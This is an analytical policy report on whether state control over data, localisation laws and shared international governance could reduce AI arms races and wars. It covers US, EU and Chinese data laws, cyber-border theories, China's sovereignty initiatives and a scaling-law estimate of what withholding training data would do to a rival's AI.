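# Can national control over data prevent AI arms races and wars between states?

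## What does it mean for a state to control data, and how could that bear on war?

Data sovereignty is a state's legal and practical control over data produced or held in its territory, including who may use them and whether they may leave the country. Governments have sought it for reasons ranging from privacy to censorship. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many have also sought it because developers need data to build artificial intelligence (AI), which armies have begun to use, for instance to guide drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Some governments and writers argue that if each state controls its own data and states govern the most advanced AI together, no state will gain much by trying to dominate the technology, and arms races and wars will become less likely.

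The argument combines two separable proposals and uses terms that governments use loosely. Data localisation requires organisations to store or process certain data inside the country. It is one tool of data sovereignty, but a state can have such a rule and still lack much of the control that sovereignty implies. AI sovereignty is broader, covering a state's control over the data, chips, energy, skilled people and models it needs to build and run AI. Under shared governance, several states jointly make and enforce decisions about advanced AI, its data or its benefits.

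Data are the cheapest part of AI for a state to control. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief from a Moroccan think tank, argues that a parliament can assert control over data by passing a law, while leadership in every layer of AI would cost even an advanced economy trillions of dollars. Countries without a chip industry therefore tend to begin with data. At a 2026 conference of privacy professionals, Bojana Bellamy of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership said that many more countries had begun in the past year to treat data and AI sovereignty as industrial policy, according to LaCasse's *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation*.

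### A hospital archive at home, on foreign servers

A state can have data within its borders without having sole legal authority or practical control over it. For example, a public hospital might keep its patient archive in a data centre in its own country, on servers that belong to a foreign company. The files have never left the country, so the hospital has obeyed any localisation rule, and its own government can legislate about them. But the company also answers to the state where it has its headquarters. Its engineers run the servers, so they can copy the files, hand them over or switch the service off. Encryption limits this if only the hospital holds the keys, but a company that has to process the files usually needs them in readable form.

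In 2019, France chose Microsoft's cloud to host its Health Data Hub, a database meant to open the health records of tens of millions of people to researchers. *France moves public health data from Microsoft to French cloud provider* (Leistner, 2026) recounts that French regulators objected because US authorities could demand the records from an American provider under American law, even though the records were stored in France.

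The legal basis for that worry is fairly recent. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the case against Microsoft, the US Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether an American email provider must obey a warrant for messages that it controlled but had chosen to store abroad. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Under section 2713 of the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a provider must disclose records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

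Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a French Senate report on a bill about public contracts for digital services, notes that using this power requires a warrant from an American judge, issued on reasonable grounds for thinking that the material will serve as evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. But Richard also describes section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant.

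Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, told a French Senate hearing that he could not guarantee that data from French public bodies would never reach the US government. He added that "it has never happened before", Kunert reported for The Register. Microsoft also undertook to contest any US demand for such data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. The testimony is evidence that the legal power exists, but not that anyone has used it on French records. A health ministry in peacetime may find that tolerable, but a defence ministry planning for a dispute with the provider's home state has to consider that the power could be used.

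Although France is rich and had the law on its side, it needed about six years to get from a promise to leave Microsoft to a new contract for one database. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a teaching case on the affair, reports that in early February 2026 the government had still not kept that promise, made in 2020, and that a legal duty to use sovereign hosting had been in force since May 2024 without the decree needed to carry it out. Ministers then announced the move and chose Scaleway, a French company, with full operation due between late 2026 and early 2027. Scaleway did not yet fully meet France's own standard. When it was selected, it wrote of a "roadmap" towards SecNumCloud, the state certificate that attests, among other things, protection from foreign laws that apply abroad. Services with that certificate cost 25 to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to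 audit figures that Richard cites. In November 2026, France's Court of Audit regretted that sovereignty was still only partial in the hospitals' own data warehouses, on which the state had spent €75 million, as Boero (2026) reported in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*.

### The data that AI systems use

A health archive is only one kind of data used for AI, and the value of controlling data depends a good deal on what kind it is.

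Developers first train a model on public data, mostly text, images and computer code from the open web, so that it picks up general patterns of language or vision. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that Singapore trained the first models of its SEA-LION project, which serves Southeast Asian languages, on 980 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word), and puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 13 trillion. Such data are non-rival, meaning that one party can copy and use them without leaving less for anyone else. A state that tightens its rules does not recover the copies that developers abroad have already made.

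For later training, developers use curated or generated data, which are smaller collections that people have selected, written or labelled, or that another AI model has produced. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Singapore built its second set of models by taking Llama 3, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to adapt, and training it further on regional languages and on examples of instructions and good responses. Taiwan did much the same with government and media data to make its model TAIDE, on a budget of $7.4 million. The choice of data can matter politically. When a user asked a different Taiwanese model, from the national academy, about National Day, it gave the date of China's national day, 1 October. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent things, but Chavez thinks training data from China probably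 made the problem worse.

Operational data are the records that an organisation collects through its work and shares with few outsiders. Examples include a hospital's scans matched with diagnoses, a bank's transactions, and a navy's sonar recordings with notes on what each detected object turned out to be. These datasets can also be large. India's national health system links 780 million medical records, according to the Policy Center for the New South. Operational data differ from other data because substitutes are hard to find. To tell a submarine from a whale, a model needs recordings of submarines, which navies do not publish online.

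Armed forces guarded their operational recordings long before anyone spoke of data sovereignty, so a new data law adds little to military secrecy. The newer laws affect civilian operational data more, such as health, location and financial records, which companies would otherwise sell or send abroad.

### The main laws

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is based on the rights of the people whom the data describe. It also applies to organisations outside Europe that handle EU residents' personal data. Such data may go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, including the UK, Japan and Switzerland. For other destinations, the sender normally needs a safeguard, such as standard contract clauses or binding rules within a corporate group. The GDPR sets conditions on transfers but does not require anyone to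 keep data in Europe. When a regulator blocks a transfer to protect a patient, a foreign developer may lose the data, even though the regulator did not intend to slow a weapons programme.

China's Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, centres on the state's interests. According to the translation in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), the law grades data by their importance and by the harm a leak would do. The top grade is "core national data", which bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Article 25 provides for export controls on certain data. Article 36 forbids anyone to give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or police force without official approval, and Article 2 extends liability to people abroad whose handling of data harms China's security. The Personal Information Protection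 Law, translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), took effect on 1 November 2021. Like the GDPR, it gives people rights over their data, including a say in how companies use them, and it adds strict rules on transfers abroad.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but since 8 April 2025 a federal rule has prohibited or restricted dealings that would give "countries of concern" access to government-related data or to large sets of Americans' genomic, location, biometric, health or financial records. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university's guide for its researchers, lists the six countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The US Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes the measures as "effectively export controls". One reason it gives for them is that adversaries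 could use the data to develop AI and military capabilities. Of the regimes described here, this one has the official rationale that most directly links personal data to a rival's weapons.

The United States and China thus both restrict the data that leaves their territory while seeking access to data abroad. The United States seeks that access through the CLOUD Act, and China through its National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services inside and outside the country. A third state that stores its records with an American or Chinese firm has to consider both policies.

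States are moving towards tighter control of data flows. Restrictions on these flows more than doubled worldwide between 2017 and 2021, according to a commentary in Fortune (2024). In late 2023 the United States, long the main advocate of open flows, dropped its request that the World Trade Organization prohibit data localisation rules for electronic commerce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes a tension between the best-performing AI systems, which draw on data from around the world, and laws that increasingly restrict transfers between countries.

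### Where "cyber sovereignty" came from

The idea that a state should rule its own part of the digital world is older than the AI boom. *The sovereignty trap*, an essay from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), identifies an early form of it in a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet. The white paper classed the internet as "key national infrastructure" and so placed it under the country's sovereign jurisdiction. The stated concern was security, which for Beijing included public opinion that might threaten Communist Party rule. In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea to the UN General Assembly in a draft "International Code of Conduct for Information Security", which described policy on internet governance as "the sovereign right of states".

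Until the proposal, engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments had run the internet through loose cooperation. China wanted governments alone to decide. Europeans later took up "digital sovereignty", a similar phrase with a different history, because they worried about depending on American companies. Many poorer countries use either term to mean having a digital economy of their own. DFRLab accepts that these concerns are legitimate but argues that the vocabulary lends respectability to governments that want to control what their citizens read. Because governments use these terms for such different aims, two that both endorse data sovereignty may agree on very little.

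### Races and wars

An AI arms race exists when rival states speed up AI development, mainly for military advantage, because each fears the other's progress. This fear distinguishes an arms race from a rush for commercial gain. The most extreme outcome is dominance, a lead in AI large enough for one state to impose its will on the others.

States can slide into a race even if none of them means to attack. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. For example, a government might ban the export of its citizens' location records and fill a guarded site with compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models, only to protect itself from spying and from having its service cut off. Its neighbours would see a closed facility with obvious military uses that they cannot inspect, and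 they might start building too. Chinese law provides for responding in kind, at least in trade. Article 26 of the Data Security Law allows reciprocal measures against any country that discriminates against China over data or data technology.

A commitment problem arises when states cannot credibly bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later gain by breaking. Two rivals might both prefer to halt military AI at its current level. But if one of them could secretly pull ahead in three years, the other has little reason to trust its promise today. The other may then refuse the deal or, in the worst case, attack while it is still stronger. Such deals therefore depend heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply. Limits on data are hard to verify because someone can copy data and leave the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

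Arms races and wars do not always occur together. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for four decades without fighting each other directly. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 with no arms race between them. A claim that control over data prevents both therefore needs two tests. The test for arms races is whether rivals would build more slowly because they feared each other less, and the test for wars is whether a government weighing the use of force would find it less attractive or less urgent.

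A measure could help prevent arms races but not wars, or the reverse. Localisation, for instance, puts a country's most valuable records in known buildings on its own soil, and the World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* (2025) raises the possibility that data centres could become targets in a conflict. The Policy Center for the New South fears that models trained on separate national data will contradict one another and deepen mistrust between governments. This is conjecture about future systems, but if it came true, it would make disputes harder to settle even between states that had stopped racing.

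### Dividing authority or pooling it

Under national control, each government decides about its own data and owes other governments no say. Under shared governance, a state accepts decisions it would not have made alone and gets a voice in decisions about what others do. The 2011 code of conduct is easy to mistake for shared governance because four states presented it jointly at the UN in the language of international rules, but under it governments would leave each other alone. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is a little closer to shared governance. According to a Singaporean regulator at the conference LaCasse covered, its members respect one another's data rules and economic interests, and data still cross their borders with little friction, but each member keeps its own rules.

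The European Union has gone furthest in governing data jointly. Its members share one data protection law, and when the Commission judges a foreign country's protection adequate, the decision holds for all of them. The GDPR is shared governance among EU members, though it looks like sovereignty to the United States or China. It rests on courts and institutions that took decades to build among states that had stopped regarding each other as military threats. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement. To enforce limits on AI jointly, each might have to let the other's inspectors near the data that the American bulk-data rule and China's Data Security Law keep out of foreign hands.

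## Why might control over data make states less likely to race or fight?

There are four arguments that control over data makes races and wars less likely. States might deny a would-be dominant power the data it needs, put borders around their networks to make attacks harder, end their dependence on foreign AI, or agree to leave each other's data alone. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can reject one and accept another. Two American scholars have made the argument about borders in full, and China's government has made most of the argument about leaving each other's data alone. This report has assembled the arguments about denial and dependence from points made by various writers, who do not themselves combine them into a case for peace.

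### Denial

If every state kept its data at home, no single state might be able to gather enough to dominate the rest. DFRLab comes close to this idea in its essay when it lists the forms that sovereign AI can take. One is to keep foreign companies and governments away from resources that they would otherwise use to train models, such as datasets, chips, critical minerals and the workers who prepare data. DFRLab does not suggest that this would keep the peace. Anyone who thinks it would has to assume that:

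1. a state needs data from many countries, as well as its own, to build AI strong enough to dominate others;
2. enough governments can and will keep those data from it;
3. it cannot make up the shortfall from other sources;
4. governments that see no way to dominate will stop racing, and their rivals will stop fearing them.

A country can most plausibly deny a rival useful data when the data describe that country itself. Suppose a great power wants an AI system that can plan how to sabotage other countries' electricity grids. Grid operators' records of how each grid behaves under strain would help a lot. A government that keeps its operators' records at home makes the system less useful against its own grid, even if neighbouring countries share theirs. But this protects only one country from one kind of attack, which falls well short of preventing dominance.

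For more general abilities, such as writing software or reading medical scans, data from one country can often replace data from another. The argument's weakest premise is therefore that the leading state cannot replace the data other states withhold. Its developers already have copies of much of the public web, and they can generate data or train on another model's outputs. Its spies can also steal data that its companies cannot buy. The better these substitutes work, the less other states achieve by withholding data.

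Governments would also find it hard to maintain a joint refusal to sell data. If nineteen countries refuse to sell their hospital scans, the twentieth can ask a high price. A country that breaks an oil embargo has to keep shipping oil, which gives others time to notice and press it to stop. Data are not used up, so a single sale can supply the buyer permanently. National control is enough to protect data about one's own country, but denying a great power general capabilities would also require shared governance, including at least a joint agreement not to sell and a way to detect violations.

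Current data restrictions are meant to help states stay ahead in a race rather than prevent one. The United States and China both guard their own data while seeking other countries' data, and their rivals are likely to see this as an attempt to stay ahead.

### Borders in cyberspace

According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty drew on an analogy with territory, in which states should control the flow of data just as they control their physical borders. In *Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age*, Demchak and Dombrowski (2011) applied the analogy to security. Writing soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, a malicious program that disrupted the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear plants, they expected governments to respond to such threats by building national borders online. Their model was the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended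 the Thirty Years' War in 1648. In their account, states gradually settled and hardened their borders over the following centuries, which helped them keep order at home and grow richer, and gave them a recognised territory to defend.

They expect online borders to work in much the same way:

1. Governments can build borders in cyberspace, because people made and maintain every cable, server and program in it. China already sent its international traffic through just three main gateways.
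2. Filters at the border stop most remote attacks, so attackers have to send people into the country instead of data.
3. Sending people costs more and takes more coordination. The attacker has to trust agents far away, and the target's security services have more chances to notice them.
4. Data that cross a border carry a mark of their origin, so the victim of an attack can trace it to some state's territory.
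5. The government of that territory has to stop the attack or let the victim reach in and stop it. If it does neither, other states can presume that it supports the attack.
6. Governments can then use deterrence, law and diplomacy against online attacks as they do against physical ones, and relations become more stable.

Attackers disabled government and banking services in Estonia in 2007. Demchak and Dombrowski cite this as the kind of attack that "patriotic hackers" can launch across a border while their own government claims it knows nothing and can do nothing. They expect that with recognised borders in cyberspace, that government would have to act or take the blame. They also expect attackers to reach fewer countries at once, leaving more of the victim's allies unharmed and able to help.

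Wars would still happen in the bordered world. They would keep their old features, including "tensions, collateral damage, revenge myths, and arms races", and governments would manage them about as well as they would have without the internet. Even if the whole argument holds, it supports only the conclusion that states would be less likely to fight over attacks whose perpetrators they cannot identify, and it gives no reason to expect a slower AI arms race.

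These borders also differ from data sovereignty. Demchak and Dombrowski mostly want to filter what comes into a country, while data sovereignty mostly concerns what leaves it and who may use it. A law that keeps patients' records in France does not stop a malicious program from entering a French hospital's network. The two overlap on theft, since officials who inspect outgoing traffic might catch someone copying industrial secrets.

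In *Cyber Sovereignty and Online Borders Do Not Improve International Security*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zylberberg and Ott raise three objections to the idea that online borders bring security.

One objection is that an attacker in one country can easily slip into a network in another. Demchak and Dombrowski agree that attacks are easy now and propose borders as the remedy, so the objection holds only if attacks would stay easy once borders were in place. For most attackers, they probably would not. But Stuxnet reached the Iranian plants partly on infected USB sticks, and Demchak and Dombrowski conclude that disconnection from the internet no longer guarantees safety. A national filter is a weaker barrier than having no connection at all, so Stuxnet, which they treat as the start of the age of borders, would probably have got past one.

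Zylberberg and Ott also expect attackers to get round borders with tools such as virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic comes from, and end-to-end encryption, which hides its contents from inspectors. Demchak and Dombrowski answer that borders would hold back the vast majority of hackers, who lack exceptional skills. This is a good answer for crime but a poor one for war, because states employ the most skilled hackers. Demchak (2017), in *Key Trends across a Maturing Cyberspace affecting U.S. and China Future Influences*, written testimony to a US congressional commission, put low- and middling-skilled people at about 80% of the criminal hacking market. The truly skilled made up 10 to 15%, worked for states or transnational organisations, and would get through most defences. The objection therefore stands against the argument's weakest premise, that filters stop the attacks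 that could lead to war. If skilled attackers can also disguise where they are, victims will struggle to hold the right government responsible.

The remaining objection is that online threats come from people who organise attacks in the physical world, where borders are far from perfect, but it mostly fails. Demchak and Dombrowski rely on the same fact when they hold a government responsible for attacks from its soil, because the attackers live somewhere and someone there can arrest them. The objection counts only against expecting filters alone to stop attacks.

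Zylberberg and Ott add a warning that matters more for arms races than any of the three. Governments that feel threatened online undertake military and intelligence operations to protect themselves, and other states may take these for hostile acts. Demchak and Dombrowski's article contains an example. They regard founding a military cyber command as the clearest sign that a state is building a border, and they approve of the American command's power to attack because they think a good defence has to disrupt attacks before they arrive. In a footnote they record that China announced its own cyber warfare unit in 2010 and called it a defensive response to the American command. The command that was supposed to guard the border thus started a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures lead another to arm.

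The historical analogy is also shaky. Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations judge present trends against a past that is "largely imaginary". If he is right, we cannot learn much from 1648 about what borders do. The argument can still hold, because a government might restrain its hackers for fear of the consequences, but it would then rest on that mechanism alone.

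Borders may also do harm if only one side has them. In her 2017 testimony, Demchak accused China of taking technology from wealthier countries with open networks while controlling its own networks. She still wanted democracies to accept borders. But she expected a "conflictual" world and called for an alliance of perhaps 40 democracies, with at least 900 million citizens, to defend their networks together.

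A state can filter its own traffic through national control alone, but the rule that governments are responsible for attacks from their soil works only if other governments accept it. Demchak and Dombrowski expect states to set their online borders by formal agreement and to calm crises through UN agencies. That would be a limited form of shared governance, because it would set rules about attacks but leave each state free to build whatever AI it liked.

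### Independence from foreign AI

A government has two reasons to fear a rival that leads in AI. The rival might use its lead to attack, or it might threaten to withdraw AI services that the country depends on. If a country's tax office, hospitals and air-traffic planners all used models from one foreign supplier, the supplier's government could threaten to switch them off in a trade dispute. The threat would be much weaker if the country had working models of its own, even worse ones. *The sovereignty trap* treats such fears as real, noting widespread concern that the United States could unilaterally shut down other countries' digital infrastructure.

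As an argument about races and wars, this needs several premises:

1. States race mainly because they fear for their security, and much less because they want to dominate.
2. Much of that fear comes from depending on AI that a foreign government could cut off or use as leverage.
3. States can gain enough control over their own AI to end the dependence.
4. When many states have capable AI, a leader has less to win by pulling further ahead, because the others can do without it and resist it.

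*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes competition between states to the need to protect themselves in a world without a central authority, rather than to a desire for dominance. But it adds that states therefore try to preserve their power relative to others, and that a rising state alarms its rivals. If that is right, a state that doesn't depend on any other will still worry when another pulls ahead.

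The weakest premise is that the fear comes largely from dependence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if the United States alone had AI that outperformed people at most or all mental tasks. It might be able to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run very effective influence campaigns abroad. It could do all of this to countries that don't buy its AI, and a country that trains its own models in its own data centres is about as exposed to a new weapon as one that rents them. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead would really let one state impose its will on everyone else, including nuclear powers. But they point out that a government that believed the lead would allow this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

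The argument also relies on two kinds of independence, which differ greatly in cost. To weaken a threat to cut off its access to foreign AI, a country needs a fallback that works. This can be cheap, as Taiwan adapted Meta's free model for a few million dollars. But for the leading country to gain little from its lead, several others would need AI close to the best in the world. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes AI sovereignty as a continuum and notes that large American companies dominate AI infrastructure, the most widely used models, data and benchmarks. Most states can therefore hope for the fallback at best. Even then they may exchange one dependence for another, because a government that replaces a foreign cloud with its own data centre will often fill it with foreign chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has promoted "sovereign AI" to governments since early 2024, and by May of that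 year it was describing this to investors as a multibillion-dollar business, according to DFRLab.

States may also race to become independent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that nations and alliances with more control over their AI will hold a strategic advantage over those with less. A government that believes this has a reason to keep building long after it has secured a fallback. According to an article in Lawfare, widespread pursuit of strong AI sovereignty makes an "all-out AI arms race" more likely.

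This argument requires only national control, though small countries might pool money and computers to build a shared fallback. That control must cover far more than data, because a country with excellent data but no chips still depends on whoever sells chips.

### Mutual recognition, as China presents it

States could agree to respect each other's authority instead of trying to shut rivals out or match them. China's government has proposed this to other states in three official texts.

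China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks states in its *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020) to respect "the sovereignty, jurisdiction and governance of data of other States". It says they should not obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission. If their police need such data, they should request it through judicial assistance or a similar agreement. States should also oppose mass surveillance of other states and not tell their own companies to bring home data they gather abroad. Under these rules, an American court would have to ask France for French health records instead of getting them through Microsoft. The ministry adds that when two states agree on access to data, they should not infringe the judicial sovereignty or data security of a third. Such agreements were relevant at the time because the CLOUD Act had made it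 possible for foreign governments to request data directly from American companies, as the Belfer Center explains.

The ministry extended the principle to AI in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It says that countries that supply AI products should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that receive them, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another state's internal affairs. It also says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The ministry calls on countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in military uses of AI, but it proposes no limits on those uses.

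A different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the third text, the Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative, in November 2024. It calls for data to move freely unless this would harm national security, public interests or privacy, and for governments to respect each other's security measures. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter that annotated the initiative's opening provisions, found few new ideas in it and pointed out that it avoids the question of government access to data.

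The ministry names peace and security among its aims, but the three texts do not explain how respect for sovereignty would prevent a race or a war. With the missing steps added, the argument has these premises:

1. Governments quarrel, and sometimes arm, because others interfere with their data and their politics, through spying, court orders to companies or influence campaigns.
2. If they recognised each other's authority, they would give up such interference.
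3. Each could trust the others to keep the promise, including in secret and including after one of them had pulled ahead in AI.
4. These quarrels contribute enough to races and wars that ending them would make a difference.

The proposal's main strength is that it requires little of rivals who dislike each other. They need not agree about democracy, open their laboratories or obey a common authority. It is also symmetrical on paper, because China would give up the same reach into other countries that it wants the United States to give up. Demchak urges democracies to organise against China, but she thought China's opening position was reasonable. She noted that foreign companies have to obey local laws on taxes, hiring and the environment, and that no other demand for sovereignty had been dismissed so simply, except in industries directly involved in war.

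Trust is the weakest point. Patell and Guest examine a similar promise, a US commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and identify two difficulties. First, power may shift. A penalty large enough to deter a government today, such as damage to its reputation, may look trivial compared with what it could gain once it has overwhelming superiority. Second, new leaders may not share their predecessors' intentions, and even the leaders who made the promise may be tempted by the prospect of dominance. A public vow to respect sovereignty proves little, since a government that planned to break it would make the same vow. Still, Patell and Guest suggest that if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking.

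Geopolitechs reads China's 2020 initiative as an explicit promise that Beijing would not make Chinese companies hand over data from abroad. American officials had worried about this because of China's intelligence laws. Those laws bind Chinese companies, whereas the initiative only suggests how states should behave. The Arab League and the African Union signed joint statements with China based on the initiative, but Western governments hardly responded. DigiChina, which lists the meetings where Chinese officials promoted the initiative, found that they did this much less in 2021.

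Critics object that governments can use data sovereignty to justify censorship. In *China's data security initiative still stuck in the sovereignty box* (2020), the Internet Governance Project criticizes China for treating data as belonging to states, and data security as a collective right that states safeguard rather than a right of individual users. DFRLab fears that governments that claim national data will watch their citizens more closely to collect the data and to police transfers abroad. It also warns that a model trained mostly on autocratic material might classify a free press or a political opposition as a threat. An article in Just Security predicts that models built under authoritarian supervision will leave out criticism of the authorities.

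These are serious harms, but a country can censor its citizens and still live at peace with its neighbours. The objection matters for war mainly because governments disagree about what counts as interference. According to Demchak and Dombrowski, China's leaders saw Western social media as tools of subversion and saw American influence behind US-sponsored discussions of an open internet. If China and the United States both promised not to interfere, they would soon disagree about whether an uncensored news site broke the promise.

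Secret programmes are the greater danger for arms races. A rule against taking another state's data without permission also prohibits much of the spying that states use to learn what their rivals are building. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show which model is being trained inside. If both sides kept the rule, each would know less about the other's military AI and might well assume the worst.

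Mutual recognition can begin with national control and a promise, but the promise will reassure other states only if they share governance. China partly accepts the need for shared governance. It supports United Nations talks on an international institution for AI, and 29 states founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, as China Policy reports in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. But China's 2023 initiative calls for decisions by consensus, with full respect for differences between countries' policies, and does not mention states inspecting each other's AI.

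## Would withholding data limit what a rival's AI can do?

A promise to leave other states' data alone works only as far as those states trust it. Withholding data requires less trust, because a government can keep its own records at home whatever its neighbours do. But withholding can hold back a would-be dominant power only if that power's AI becomes clearly worse without the records. Withholding ordinary text probably would not have this effect, because a developer with plenty of chips has several ways to make do with less. The technical case for withholding is much stronger for rare records that only a few organisations hold, though armed forces hold many of these and intend to use them.

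### Data compared with chips

The usual advice to governments that want to control AI is to control chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) support this advice by rating the inputs to AI, and the trained model, on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect each one, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how easily it can be measured, and how far a few suppliers dominate it.

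| | Compute | Data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | High |

Most of the differences between chips and data follow from chips being physical objects. Anyone who wants to use a chip has to own it or rent time on it, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Two developers can't use the same processing time. Data are non-rival, so a thousand developers can train on the same text at once, and anyone who downloads a published dataset can pass it on at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. A dataset is just as easy to copy as an algorithm.

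Advanced chips also depend on very few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over any of the three can delay a rival's plans. No government has comparable control over the supply of text, which comes from millions of people and websites.

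Researchers who model competition between states tend to treat chips as decisive too. *AI Sovereignty* lists datasets, chips, electricity, water and skilled workers as things a state might try to degrade in an adversary. But it then assumes that a nation's total computing capability determines its power in AI, so in its model a loss of data can matter only indirectly.

Sastry and colleagues admit a gap in the case for controlling chips, since some dangerous systems, such as specialised military AI, need few of them. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) build their argument in *Data-Centric AI Governance* on such systems. They think regulators pay too much attention to model size and too little to data, because a small model with sufficiently specific data can do as well as a large one.

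One cited example is image segmentation, in which a model divides a picture into regions and labels what each contains. Relief agencies can use it to assess damaged buildings, and armies can use it to pick targets. On a common test, a model from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong scored 81.7 out of 100, while a Google model with almost 18 times as many parameters (the values a model learns in training) scored 73.4. This is good evidence that performance doesn't depend only on size, but weak evidence that withholding data would hold a rival back, because the test data were public and the two models also differed in design. If anything, it shows that a team with a modest model can beat a much larger company using data that anyone can download.

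Gupta and colleagues' more general argument is better. They suggest that a model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about the design of chemical weapons, however large it was, because some knowledge has to come from data that contain it or allow a model to work it out. Withholding data is harder when a model can combine harmless facts into a sensitive one, because a government that guards the sensitive fact may have published all the harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues want regulators to keep dangerous material out of training sets. They do not propose that states withhold data from each other, but their argument implies that withholding might work for knowledge that a rival's model can't find in or infer from other data.

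### Halving the data

For general-purpose language models, we can estimate the effect of having less text. Developers judge these models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to several hundred training runs to describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the results poorly, both because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded them and because the fitting software had stopped too early. They estimated new ones from 240 of the runs:

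L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model's loss can fall below the first number, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the dataset grows.

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.8172, 0.0444 and 0.0316, so the loss is about 1.893. If other states could somehow withhold half of the tokens, the last term would rise to 0.0407 and the loss would go up by about 0.009, or 0.5%. The developer could get back to the original loss by giving the model about 1.9 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so training would take about as much compute as before, but the bigger model would need nearly twice as much compute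 each time someone used it.

The formula gives these results for other cuts:

| Tokens left | Rise in loss | Parameters needed to offset it | Training compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001 (0.07%) | 1.08 times | 0.98 times |
| 50% | 0.009 (0.5%) | 1.9 times | 0.97 times |
| 25% | 0.021 (1.1%) | 6.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 0.042 (2.2%) | about 3,000 times | about 300 times |

Losing a tenth of a developer's training text would have little effect on its AI. If the developer lost nine-tenths, it could not realistically make up for the loss by building a bigger model, and with less than about 9% of the text left, no model of any size could make up for it. Withholding data could therefore limit a rival's AI in principle, but other states would have to withhold most of the world's text.

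The damage is more serious than the percentages suggest, for two reasons. First, most of a model's loss, or prediction error, is a floor that no developer can reduce, and halving the data adds about 12% to the rest. Second, missing data become harder to replace as models grow. A model that already had 4 trillion parameters would need almost six times as many, rather than 1.9 times, to make up for losing half of the same 15 trillion tokens. This matters because compute is growing much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. Supporters of withholding data can fairly say that data will become scarcer relative to chips.

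These figures are rough. The largest runs behind the formula had about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the example goes some 25 to 30 times beyond them. With the original, unrounded constants from 2022, halving the data raises the loss by 0.016, almost twice as much as in the example, and offsetting it takes 3.3 times the parameters. *Skaling* (2026) reports tests in which the formula's errors were roughly three to seven times as large far outside the range of the fitted runs as inside it. The example also assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models don't.

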